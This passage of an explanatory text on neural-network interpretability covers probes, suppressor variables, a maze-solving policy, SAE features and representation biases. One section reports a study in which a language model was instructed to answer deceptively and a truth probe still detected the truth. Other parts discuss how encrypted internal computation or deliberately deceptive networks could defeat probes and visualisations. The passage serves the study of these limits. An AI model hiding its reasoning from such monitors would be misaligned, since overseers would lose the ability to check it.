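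A third variant, Iago, kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the symbols for the moves. Chawla and colleagues found that the probe directions for ordinary Othello and Iago matched closely once they rotated one set to fit the other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Without the rotation, the similarity was only 0.03, the same as chance, which would suggest that the network stored the two boards separately. The unrotated comparison was misleading because it used the wrong coordinates, much as the colour probe had used the wrong variable.

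A rotation in 512 dimensions can make even random directions look alike; fitting one to them gave a similarity of 0.68. A better test is whether the rotation works on new data. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to the activations, then applied it while the network was processing new games of ordinary Othello. Applying it at any layer except the last produced almost perfect predictions for the corresponding Iago games. The network therefore appears to have learned two copies of the same board representation, one rotated relative to the other.

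Some sequences of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the two sets of rules to a few components in layers 4 and 5. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Pushing these components one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%.

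DelFlank gave a different result. On sequences that were legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, but the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. This failure probably does mean that the network lost the information, because the same DelFlank probe worked well on typical DelFlank games, so the labels were suitable. Long sequences that are legal in both games are also extremely rare in the DelFlank training data. Chawla and colleagues estimate that at most about one in 20 million DelFlank games would still be legal in ordinary Othello beyond move 12, so tracking both boards would do little to reduce the training loss. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the probe's accuracy at layer 5 to 77.4%, so the early layers seem to influence which board the network keeps.

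These experiments used one architecture, equal mixtures of two games and a single training run for each network. It is not yet known whether a network that learns many games, or learns them in unequal amounts, would share its board in the same way.

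## Inputs that vary together in the data

Inputs in real data often vary together. When they do, a network's output can correlate almost perfectly with an input the network ignores and show no correlation with one it uses.

### A used input and an ignored one

Suppose a network has to report a signal z, and it receives three inputs:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

x₃ = z + e

Suppose a network's first input is a signal z plus noise d, so x₁ = z + d. The second input measures the noise separately, so x₂ = d, and the third copies the signal with a small error e, so x₃ = z + e. The variables z, d and e are independent, with mean 0 and variances of 1, 4 and 0.01. The network outputs x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly.

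| Input | Weight | Correlation with output | Squared error after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.45 | 10 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.995 | 0 |

The last column shows the average squared error of the output when we shuffle one input's values across the dataset. Without shuffling, the error is 0. Shuffling x₂ raises the error nearly as much as shuffling x₁, but when the inputs are ranked by their correlation with the output, the ignored input comes first and x₂ comes last.

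An input like x₂ is called a suppressor. It is uncorrelated with the output, but the network uses it to cancel noise in another input. If x₂ alone rises by 1, the output falls by 1. But in the data x₂ rises only when d does, and then x₁ rises by the same amount. The covariance of x₂ with the output is therefore Cov(x₂, x₁) − Var(x₂) = 4 − 4 = 0. The two thermometers earlier had small correlations with their difference for a similar reason, but here the correlation is exactly 0.

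Least-squares training would produce these weights, including the zero on x₃, because x₁ − x₂ leaves no error for x₃ to reduce. The output correlates with x₃ only because both vary with z.

The inputs x₁ and x₂ do not interact, since the effect of each is constant. Yet x₁ alone explains 20% of the variance in z, x₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates suppression to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, as x₁ is here, and once we know its value, each cause helps us predict the others. Knowing only that x₂ = 2 doesn't help us predict z, but if we also know that x₁ = 3, then z must be 1.

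### What it means to use an input

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used an example like x₁ and x₂ to show that a linear model's weights can mislead. In brain imaging, their field, a sensor that picks up only noise could get a large weight, but a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a function originates.

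To remedy misleading weights, they proposed converting the weights w into a "pattern" by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ. The resulting pattern, Σw, is the covariance between each input and the model's output. For the three inputs above, the pattern is 1, 0 and 1. This is useful to the surgeon because x₁ and x₃ contain the signal and x₂ does not, but it is a poor guide to what the network computes.

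*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may use age to subtract the expected baseline. A doctor who sees that age is "important" to the model could wrongly conclude that older patients are more at risk. Similarly, a large weight on sex in a hiring model does not by itself show whether the model is discriminating or removing the influence of sex from another input.

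*Explainable AI needs formalization* even questions whether such a model "uses" the suppressor, since intervening on it would not change the output. The output does stay the same if we intervene on the noise at its source, because the extra noise enters both x₁ and x₂ and cancels, but it changes if we overwrite only the network's x₂ input. We need the second kind of intervention to understand the network's arithmetic.

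The same paper argues that, for most purposes of explanation, an important input must be statistically associated with the target. This requirement works for the surgeon, but it excludes too many inputs when they interact. In the balanced product x₁x₂ from earlier, each input alone is independent of the target, so neither would count as important.

### Testing explanation methods on suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested explanation methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. An image's class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. Separate noise affected the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove noise from the upper left. The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on them.

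With a strong enough signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The test then measured how well each method ranked pixels related to the class above the others. Pattern-based methods came close to a perfect AUROC of 1. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6, as did two methods based on shuffling. Some methods gave the noise-only corner much more importance than the signal-only corner.

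*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that several explanation methods give the inputs in a two-input problem. The class y is 1 or −1, x₁ is y plus noise, and x₂, the suppressor, is noise that correlates with the noise in x₁. If both noises have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the best classifier computes x₁ − 0.8x₂ and is 95% accurate, compared with 84% for x₁ alone and 50% for x₂ alone. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and shuffling all give x₂ a non-zero score, while the pattern gives it 0. When the noise in x₁ is much larger than the noise in x₂, x₂ can have more than twice the weight of x₁.

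Both studies count any importance given to a suppressor as a mistake. But the network does use the suppressor, so a score of 0 is wrong when the question is what the network computes. The studies passed methods that describe where the signal is and failed methods that describe how the classifier extracts it.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combined a suppressor with an interaction. Their inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier takes the sign of

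(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

The paper's method, PatternLocal, makes a linear approximation of the model around one data point and then measures how each input variable varies with that approximation in nearby data. It gives x₃ a score of 0, as intended. But x₁ and x₂ are also individually independent of the label, so independence from the label cannot distinguish them from x₃.

On synthetic images, PatternLocal generally did better than the other explanation methods, but simple edge detectors did about as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the input it explains, and it assumes the images are aligned.

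### A mouse trained to find cheese

In the examples so far, we knew the network's formula. The next example is a network trained to solve mazes, whose formula we have to infer from its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues trained several networks to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examines one of them, which has 3.5 million parameters and takes an image of the whole maze as input. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and in training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

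Training could not determine whether the mouse should go to the cheese or to the top right corner. The reward depended only on reaching the cheese, and the routes to the cheese and the corner were usually the same until the mouse got close to both. The last few squares provided some information, because a mouse that always went straight to the corner would miss cheese on a side branch. But "go to the cheese from anywhere" and "go to the top right, then look for cheese" would both earn the full reward, so more training on the same kind of maze would not distinguish them.

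### Regressions on the mouse's choices

The team looked at mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They fitted it on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. With four distances as predictors, it was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

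Three of the four coefficients made sense. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, if it was few steps from the decision square, and if it was close to the decision square in a straight line. Surprisingly, the mouse was also more likely to reach the cheese if the decision square was far from the corner. When the team used that distance as the only predictor, its coefficient had the opposite sign.

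A reader, Dan Braun, objected that coefficients are unreliable when the predictors correlate, and that even their signs can mislead. Ordinary linear regression shows why. Scale all variables to have variance 1, and suppose two predictors correlate at r with each other and at ρ₁ and ρ₂ with the outcome. The coefficient of the first is

β₁ = (ρ₁ − rρ₂) / (1 − r²)

If two predictors correlate with the outcome at ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.6, and with each other at r = 0.9, the first predictor's standardized regression coefficient β₁ is −0.21, even though that predictor correlates positively with the outcome. The correlation between the predictors also makes the coefficient estimates less precise, because it multiplies their variance by 1/(1 − r²).

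Peli, a member of the team, responded with a more thorough analysis of 10,000 new runs, 5,239 of which had a decision square. It started with 11 candidate predictors. Ten were distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, measured in steps or in a straight line, with the top right taken as either the corner square or the five-by-five block. The last was the position of the cheese in the image. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Used alone, only six predictors did better, and all six had negative coefficients.

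| Distance from the cheese to | Measured in | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right block | Straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 |
| Corner square | Straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 |
| Decision square | Straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 |
| Decision square | Steps | 75.4% | −1.200 |
| Top-right block | Steps | 73.5% | −0.003 |
| Corner square | Steps | 73.2% | 1.142 |

Peli kept the three predictors whose coefficients stayed clearly negative: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square and both distances from the cheese to the decision square. These three alone gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for all six.

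The two distances to the decision square correlate at 0.886, which makes the variance of their coefficients more than four times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. But neither coefficient changed sign in regressions on 200 random subsets of the predictors. The coefficient for the distance to the corner changed sign a few times, and those for the discarded predictors changed much more often. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the decision square made no difference to accuracy. Peli was therefore only weakly confident in that factor, but strongly confident in the other two.

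The weak factor matters for theory because a mouse that simply valued cheese less the longer it took to reach would respond to the number of steps, not to straight-line distance. The effect of the straight-line distance from cheese to corner also counts against that simple account, and this effect has better evidence.

These checks are good evidence for the predictors that passed, but weaker evidence against those that failed. A screen for predictors that work alone would discard the suppressor x₂. A rule against changes of sign could also discard a suppressor. For example, if x₂ were d + 0.2z, it would correlate positively with z, but the correct formula for z would still subtract it.

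There may be a real effect behind the discarded predictors. The mazes have no loops, so the only path from the cheese to the corner goes through the decision square:

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, decision) + steps(decision, corner)

If the regression already includes the steps from the cheese to the decision square, including the steps from the cheese to the corner adds information about how far the corner is from the decision square. A positive coefficient on the added variable then means that the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is further from the decision square. That would make sense if the network's choice depends on how the distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner compare.

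Peli's results fit this reading. Adding the number of steps from cheese to corner to the three surviving predictors raised the regression's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, with a coefficient of 1.099. When the regression also included the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right block, that distance had a coefficient of 1.239, and the coefficient for the number of steps fell to 0.038. The two variables seem to be proxies for each other. Peli saw no intuitive mechanism behind them and preferred not to interpret them. The regressions are inconclusive, and they do not show that the surprising sign in the original analysis was an artefact.

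### A channel that seems to track the cheese

The same ambiguity appears inside the network. Its last convolutional layer has many channels, each a grid of activations covering the image. The total activation of channel 121 is high when the path to the cheese leads up. In mazes with the cheese in its usual block, a total above 30 at a decision square means the cheese is almost certainly up, and the mouse almost always goes up.

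When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in about 95% of the mazes with a total above 30, but it usually does not find the cheese. The channel still predicts the mouse's move but no longer reliably indicates the direction of the cheese. So "go up" is a better label for the channel than "the cheese is up", although the training mazes gave no reason to prefer either label.

Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right, and its numbers are clearer. The table covers decision squares where the channel's total activation is above 30.

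| Cheese placement | Cheese is to the right | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual block | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 98% |

In the remaining 67% of mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the path to the right led to the corner. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because decision squares in training-like mazes also tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner.

An intervention supports the new label for channel 121. In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time. Setting the channel to zero raised this to 52%.

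Moving the cheese can also confirm a label. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that the activity of 11 channels about halfway through the network visibly follows the cheese as it moves around a maze. Unlike channel 121, those channels pass this test for the label "where the cheese is".

### Building inputs that separate the properties

When two properties always occur together, more data of the same kind cannot show which one a network uses. The remedy is to build inputs in which the two vary separately, as Cho and colleagues did with images that had fewer white dots but a higher proportion of them.

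For the three-input network, this takes only a few runs. The input (1, 0, 1) gives an output of 1. If we change only x₃, to −1, the output is still 1, so the near copy of the signal has no effect. If we instead change only x₂, to 1, the output falls to 0. These combinations may be rare or absent in the data, which is why the correlations did not show the difference.

For the mouse, the procedure has more steps:

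1. List the properties that could explain the behaviour and that coincide in training, such as the direction of the cheese and the direction of the corner.
2. Choose a decision square and place the cheese so that the two directions differ. Keep everything else as similar as possible.
3. Record the probability that the mouse's first move is towards the cheese.
4. Repeat this in many mazes, with the cheese above the decision square in some and to its right in others. Otherwise, a general tendency to go up could look like a preference for cheese.

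The first move is a better measure than whether the mouse arrives, because the network chooses its moves partly at random. If the mouse had a 99% chance of staying on course at each step, it would complete a 10-step path 90% of the time and a 50-step path only 61% of the time. Longer paths would then predict failure even if the network's tendency to move toward the cheese were the same in both cases. Peli raises this concern about the regressions, which predicted whether the mouse arrived.

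The same method can separate path distance from straight-line distance. The team rearranged walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. This reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, which is much stronger evidence than a regression coefficient. Changing only the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese was harder, and the results were mixed. Peli describes this experience as extensive but not rigorous. Lengthening the path from the decision square to the corner, but not the path to the cheese, could test whether the mouse compares the two distances.

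A test can separate only the properties that the researcher thought to vary. Since the mouse starts at the bottom left, the top right corner is also the furthest from its start. If the mouse ignores cheese on the left and goes to the top right, it could be heading for that corner or getting as far as possible from the start. Moving the starting point would help distinguish these two explanations, but there may be others that nobody has considered.

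The new inputs may also be unlike anything the network saw in training. The mouse almost never reaches the cheese when it is in the bottom right corner of a large maze. This could mean that the mouse prefers a different corner, or just that the network does not work well on such mazes.

Even a clean result describes only the network's behaviour. A network that subtracts one distance from another could make the same choice in every maze as a network whose channels promote competing moves, just as the two ways of computing 2x₁ + x₂ give the same output.

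## Activity that correlates with a variable but does not drive the output

Experiments on inputs and outputs can't show how a network reaches its answer, so researchers look for the relevant variables in its activations. Three properties of such a variable are easy to confuse: whether a probe can decode it, whether it accounts for much of the activity, and whether later layers use it to produce the output.

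A layer of four units is enough to separate these properties. Let a, b, c and k be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the units be

h₁ = 3a

h₂ = b

h₃ = ck

h₄ = k

The rest of the network outputs h₂ + h₃h₄. Since k² = 1, this equals b + c.

| Variable | Accuracy of a linear probe | Share of the layer's variance | Change in output if its sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 75% | 0 |
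| b | 100% | 8% | 2 |
| c | 50% | 0% | 2 |

A variable's share of variance is the fraction of the four units' total variance that a linear regression on that variable explains. It is 75% for a because h₁ has a variance of 9 and the other three units have a variance of 1 each.

The variable a ranks first by variance, but the output does not depend on it. The output depends on c as much as on b, but both measures miss c. The linear probe fails on c because c is the product of two stored numbers, as colour was in the Othello network.

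### Training a probe and checking it

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and records the activations at one layer. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the network's. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

High accuracy can come from the probe itself, which may simply memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels the whole dataset to match, so "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with these labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

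selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective.

Selectivity can be hard to interpret, because activations that identify a word also determine its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, but another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag.

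A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a given state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To rule this out, the study also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes in all 50 comparisons, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

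Random-weight baselines, like the untrained copies of BERT described earlier, check whether the network merely passes on an answer that the input already contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates the p-value for such a comparison as

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, a layer has to beat all of them to reach p = 0.048. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT passed this test. A variant of the test keeps a trained model's word embeddings and randomises only the layers above them. The final layers of a small language model beat this baseline at predicting the coordinates of places from their names, so they had probably added to what the embeddings contained.

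*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Later layers may still not use it. A probe for *a* in the toy layer could easily pass a control task even though the output does not depend on *a*.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can decode with what a network uses. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images with one to ten objects, and it did so perfectly. This kind of network divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network computes its answer from CLS.

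Researchers trained linear probes to read the total object count from single tokens, and they also used activation patching. In one patching test, one image contained objects A and B, and a second contained only A. Copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2 when they did it in the middle layers. Object A is the same in both images, so its token must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

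| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Either property can therefore be strong where the other is weak. The middle-layer object tokens seem to carry only a rough version of the count. In a test with three objects, patching the token of the one object that remained in the second image raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. This is consistent with how poorly the probes performed.

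Some of these mismatches are less surprising than they look in the table. In a standard vision transformer, an object token can affect the answer only by passing information to CLS, so it has no effect after the last such exchange, whatever a probe can read from it. The result for CLS in the middle layers also doesn't show that the network ignores the count stored there. Huang and Chang suggest that the object tokens are still sending information to CLS at that stage, which could override the patched value.

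Limited data may also partly explain the low probe accuracy. The dataset had only 750 training images, while each token has 768 coordinates, so a probe could easily fit the training images without generalising. With more data, a probe might have decoded the count more accurately from the middle-layer object tokens. The patching results come from 20 pairs of images and a single trained network.

### A truth probe split into features

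Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Decodability is Not Causality* whether the parts of the activations that matter most to a probe also matter most to the model. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then rebuilt an existing truth probe, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

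An SAE splits the activations h into features. If feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activation fᵢ, then the reading of a probe with weights w is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how much a tiny change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, which is far more than the 0.61 expected by chance but still a small overlap.

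They then removed groups of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27% of the answers, and removing 16 of them flipped 13%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. In a repeat over five random seeds with 23 features in each group, the figures were 10.5% for the shared features, 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The repeat is probably the fairest comparison, and in it the shared features had almost twice the effect of the probe-only ones.

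The probe-only features did affect the probe. Removing them shifted its reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

Another test in the paper shows that the model does use the direction the probe reads, since removing that entire direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers. The problem is using w·dᵢ to decide which features matter, because it leaves out the activation fᵢ. A feature with w·dᵢ = 5 that is never active contributes nothing to the probe's reading, while a feature with w·dᵢ = 1 and an activation of 8 contributes 8.

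Tiwari and colleagues also selected features using both numbers. The table compares groups of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by the two rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest in the model's ranking | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

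Removing the features at the top of the model's ranking had little effect, even though the ranking was based on the model's output. The ranking measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, but removing a feature may be a large change, or no change at all if the feature is inactive.

Most flipped answers went from "True" to "False". In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 86 answers in that direction and only 4 in the other. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model had not become more honest. All the main results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

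### Correct activations behind wrong answers

A probe can also recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with long stretches of filler text after each, and then asked for the value of the first key. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, often gave the wrong value. In those cases, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among all possible values. Karim and colleagues conclude that the model encoded the answer but did not use it.

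The 2% baseline seems too low, because each prompt contains only two values. A probe that could tell which values were present, but not which key each belonged to, would be right about half the time. The 74% is still higher than this, but by much less.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to the stronger conclusion that the information was lost on its way to the output. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final activation equals Z. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so the network always answers 0. A probe on the activation gives the correct answer every time the network errs. But the logit for answer 1 also reveals Z, so the information reached the logits, and the network lost it only by choosing the answer with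 the largest logit.

This suggests comparing a probe on the final activations with a probe on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did so on 193 errors by Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, using prompts with six keys. The probe on the activations was right 14.0% of the time and the probe on the logits 18.1%. A more sensitive measure of the probes' errors showed no clear difference. The test was weak because picking one of the six values in the prompt at random would be right about 17% of the time.

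### An easy feature and a hard one

A variable can also account for a large share of the activity without being more important. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, the parity function from earlier. After training, the network reported both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

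The two features have equivalent roles at the output, since each determines one answer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the experiment, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network uses both features. They took the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. With a large enough multiple, they could reverse every answer about the easy feature without changing any answer about the hard one. They could also reverse every answer about the hard feature without changing any answer about the easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller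 change than reversing those about the easy one.

Part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features comes from the order in which the network learned them. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing long after the network predicted it perfectly, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

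A network can also represent a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. Four binary inputs have 16 possible patterns, and a network can combine the inputs into various intermediate results before it computes their parity. These intermediate results take up variance that a regression on the final parity doesn't count. When the team trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance that the 16 patterns could explain, the gap disappeared.

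Prevalence and output order also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features that were present in only 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features that were present in half of it. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more variance. The bias towards easy features also has exceptions, so variance is not a reliable guide to difficulty. When image networks had to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour was the easiest to learn. It explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets, which have additional connections that skip layers.

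The difference in variance has real consequences, so one could object to calling it a bias. In *Representation biases*, new classifiers trained on the network's activations relied more on the easy feature when both features were highly and equally predictive of the label. The paper accepts that the difference is real but argues that it still biases the conclusions researchers draw. This seems right, since an analysis that found only the easy feature would miss half of what the network does.

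### Principal components and similarity scores

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot the first two. In the toy layer at the start of this section, the first component is h₁, which contains only a. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but no visible trace of the hard feature. When they kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one into even later components.

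Variance also affects comparisons between networks. Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's activations for every pair of inputs, does the same for another network, and correlates the two lists of distances. In the toy layer, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if a differs, plus 4 for each of b, ck and k that differs. Over random pairs of inputs, these distances correlate at 0.11 with those of a network that stores only b, and at 0.98 with those of a network that stores only a, so the toy network would look almost identical to a network that shares none of its output.

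Trained networks gave similar results. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs than like each other. Cosine distance, which is less directly tied to variance, gave qualitatively similar results.

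*Representation biases* suggests that a bias toward easy features could affect comparisons between AI models and brains. Very different vision models predict brain activity about equally well. One possible reason is that the easiest features dominate the activity of every model, so the prediction scores depend little on anything else. Researchers do not know whether brains have the same bias.

SAEs may have the same problem, since they are trained to minimise the squared error of reconstructed activations, which favours features with high variance. The SAE in the truth-probe study had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21, so it could have missed a feature that carries 5% of the variance, even if the model relies on that feature.

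Interventions might not reveal the omission, because researchers usually choose what to change by first looking at principal components, regressions or clusters. Changing the easy feature would confirm that it matters, and they might never think to test the hard one.

### Computing with encrypted numbers

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption to show how loosely the form of a representation can be related to its function. Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key. Homomorphic encryption also allows computation on the scrambled data. Each step produces an encrypted value that decrypts to the result of the same step on the original data.

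The number h₃ = ck in the toy layer is a very simple example. Without the key k, it is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of c, so it gives no information about c. Now suppose another unit stores dm, where d is a second variable and m is its key. Multiplying the two stored numbers gives

(ck)(dm) = (cd)(km)

This is the product cd, encrypted with the key km. The network has computed the product without storing c, d or cd in readable form. This toy scheme handles only multiplication, but fully homomorphic schemes can handle any combination of additions and multiplications.

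A network could therefore compute with variables that no simple probe can decode. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything so extreme. *Representation biases* notes that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggests that similar limits may push brains and trained networks towards simpler representations. But the example shows that a failed probe doesn't prove that a network doesn't use a variable.

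### What excites a unit and what the unit does

Researchers usually label a unit by the inputs that activate it most, and they can automate this method. A language model writes a description of the unit or SAE feature from the passages that activate it most. To score the description, another model uses it to predict activations on new passages, and the researcher compares these predictions with the real activations.

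This score tests only the path from the input to the feature. In the toy spam filter, h₁ raises the spam logit and lowers the not-spam logit. If we set both of its output weights to zero, h₁ no longer affects the output, but its activation on every message stays the same, so its description and score do too.

These descriptions can be poor even as accounts of what activates a feature. According to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a LessWrong post, automated descriptions are too narrow or too broad because they rely on the strongest activations and ignore both weaker activations and passages where the feature is inactive.

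A related method for image networks generates a synthetic image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which these images were unrelated to what the units responded to in ordinary photographs. A unit might respond to feathers in photographs, for instance, while its synthetic image showed a donut. They designed these networks to deceive, but also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from natural ones.

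The alternative is to describe a feature by its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) does this in two ways. One method applies the model's unembedding matrix directly to the feature's direction and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The other increases the feature's activation, runs the model, and lists the tokens that become more likely. A language model then turns either list into a description.

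The output-based descriptions better captured a feature's effect on the model's output, and combining them with input-based descriptions gave the best results for both inputs and outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also had people compare the two kinds of description for 100 SAE features, using the unembedding method to produce the output-based ones. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. Combining them gave a broader description in another 23% and a more accurate one in a further 23%. The output-based descriptions also helped find inputs that activated some features previously thought to be "dead" (never active).

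Applying the unembedding matrix directly to a feature ignores any computation between the feature and the network's output. A list of favoured tokens would also be misleading for the entropy neurons described earlier, which mainly change the model's confidence.

### When a probe only has to predict

A reasonable reply to these studies is that many probes don't need to explain anything. Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true, or whether a model is about to fail, may need only an accurate prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probing as an observational query, in which a classifier estimates the probability of a label given the activations. The measure of success is then the classifier's error rate.

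Activity that correlates with a variable without driving the output can be useful for detection, as the truth probe on Gemma shows. When the model was instructed to deceive, only 40% of its answers were correct, but the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that relied on the model's answers would have failed.

The reply holds as long as the probe's inputs resemble those used to test it. Tiwari and colleagues cite work showing that highly accurate probes can rely on the format of a task instead of the property they are supposed to detect. A probe that relies on such a shortcut might work well on one kind of prompt and fail on another. Testing on data in which the format and the property vary separately can expose the problem, as with the maze-solving mouse.

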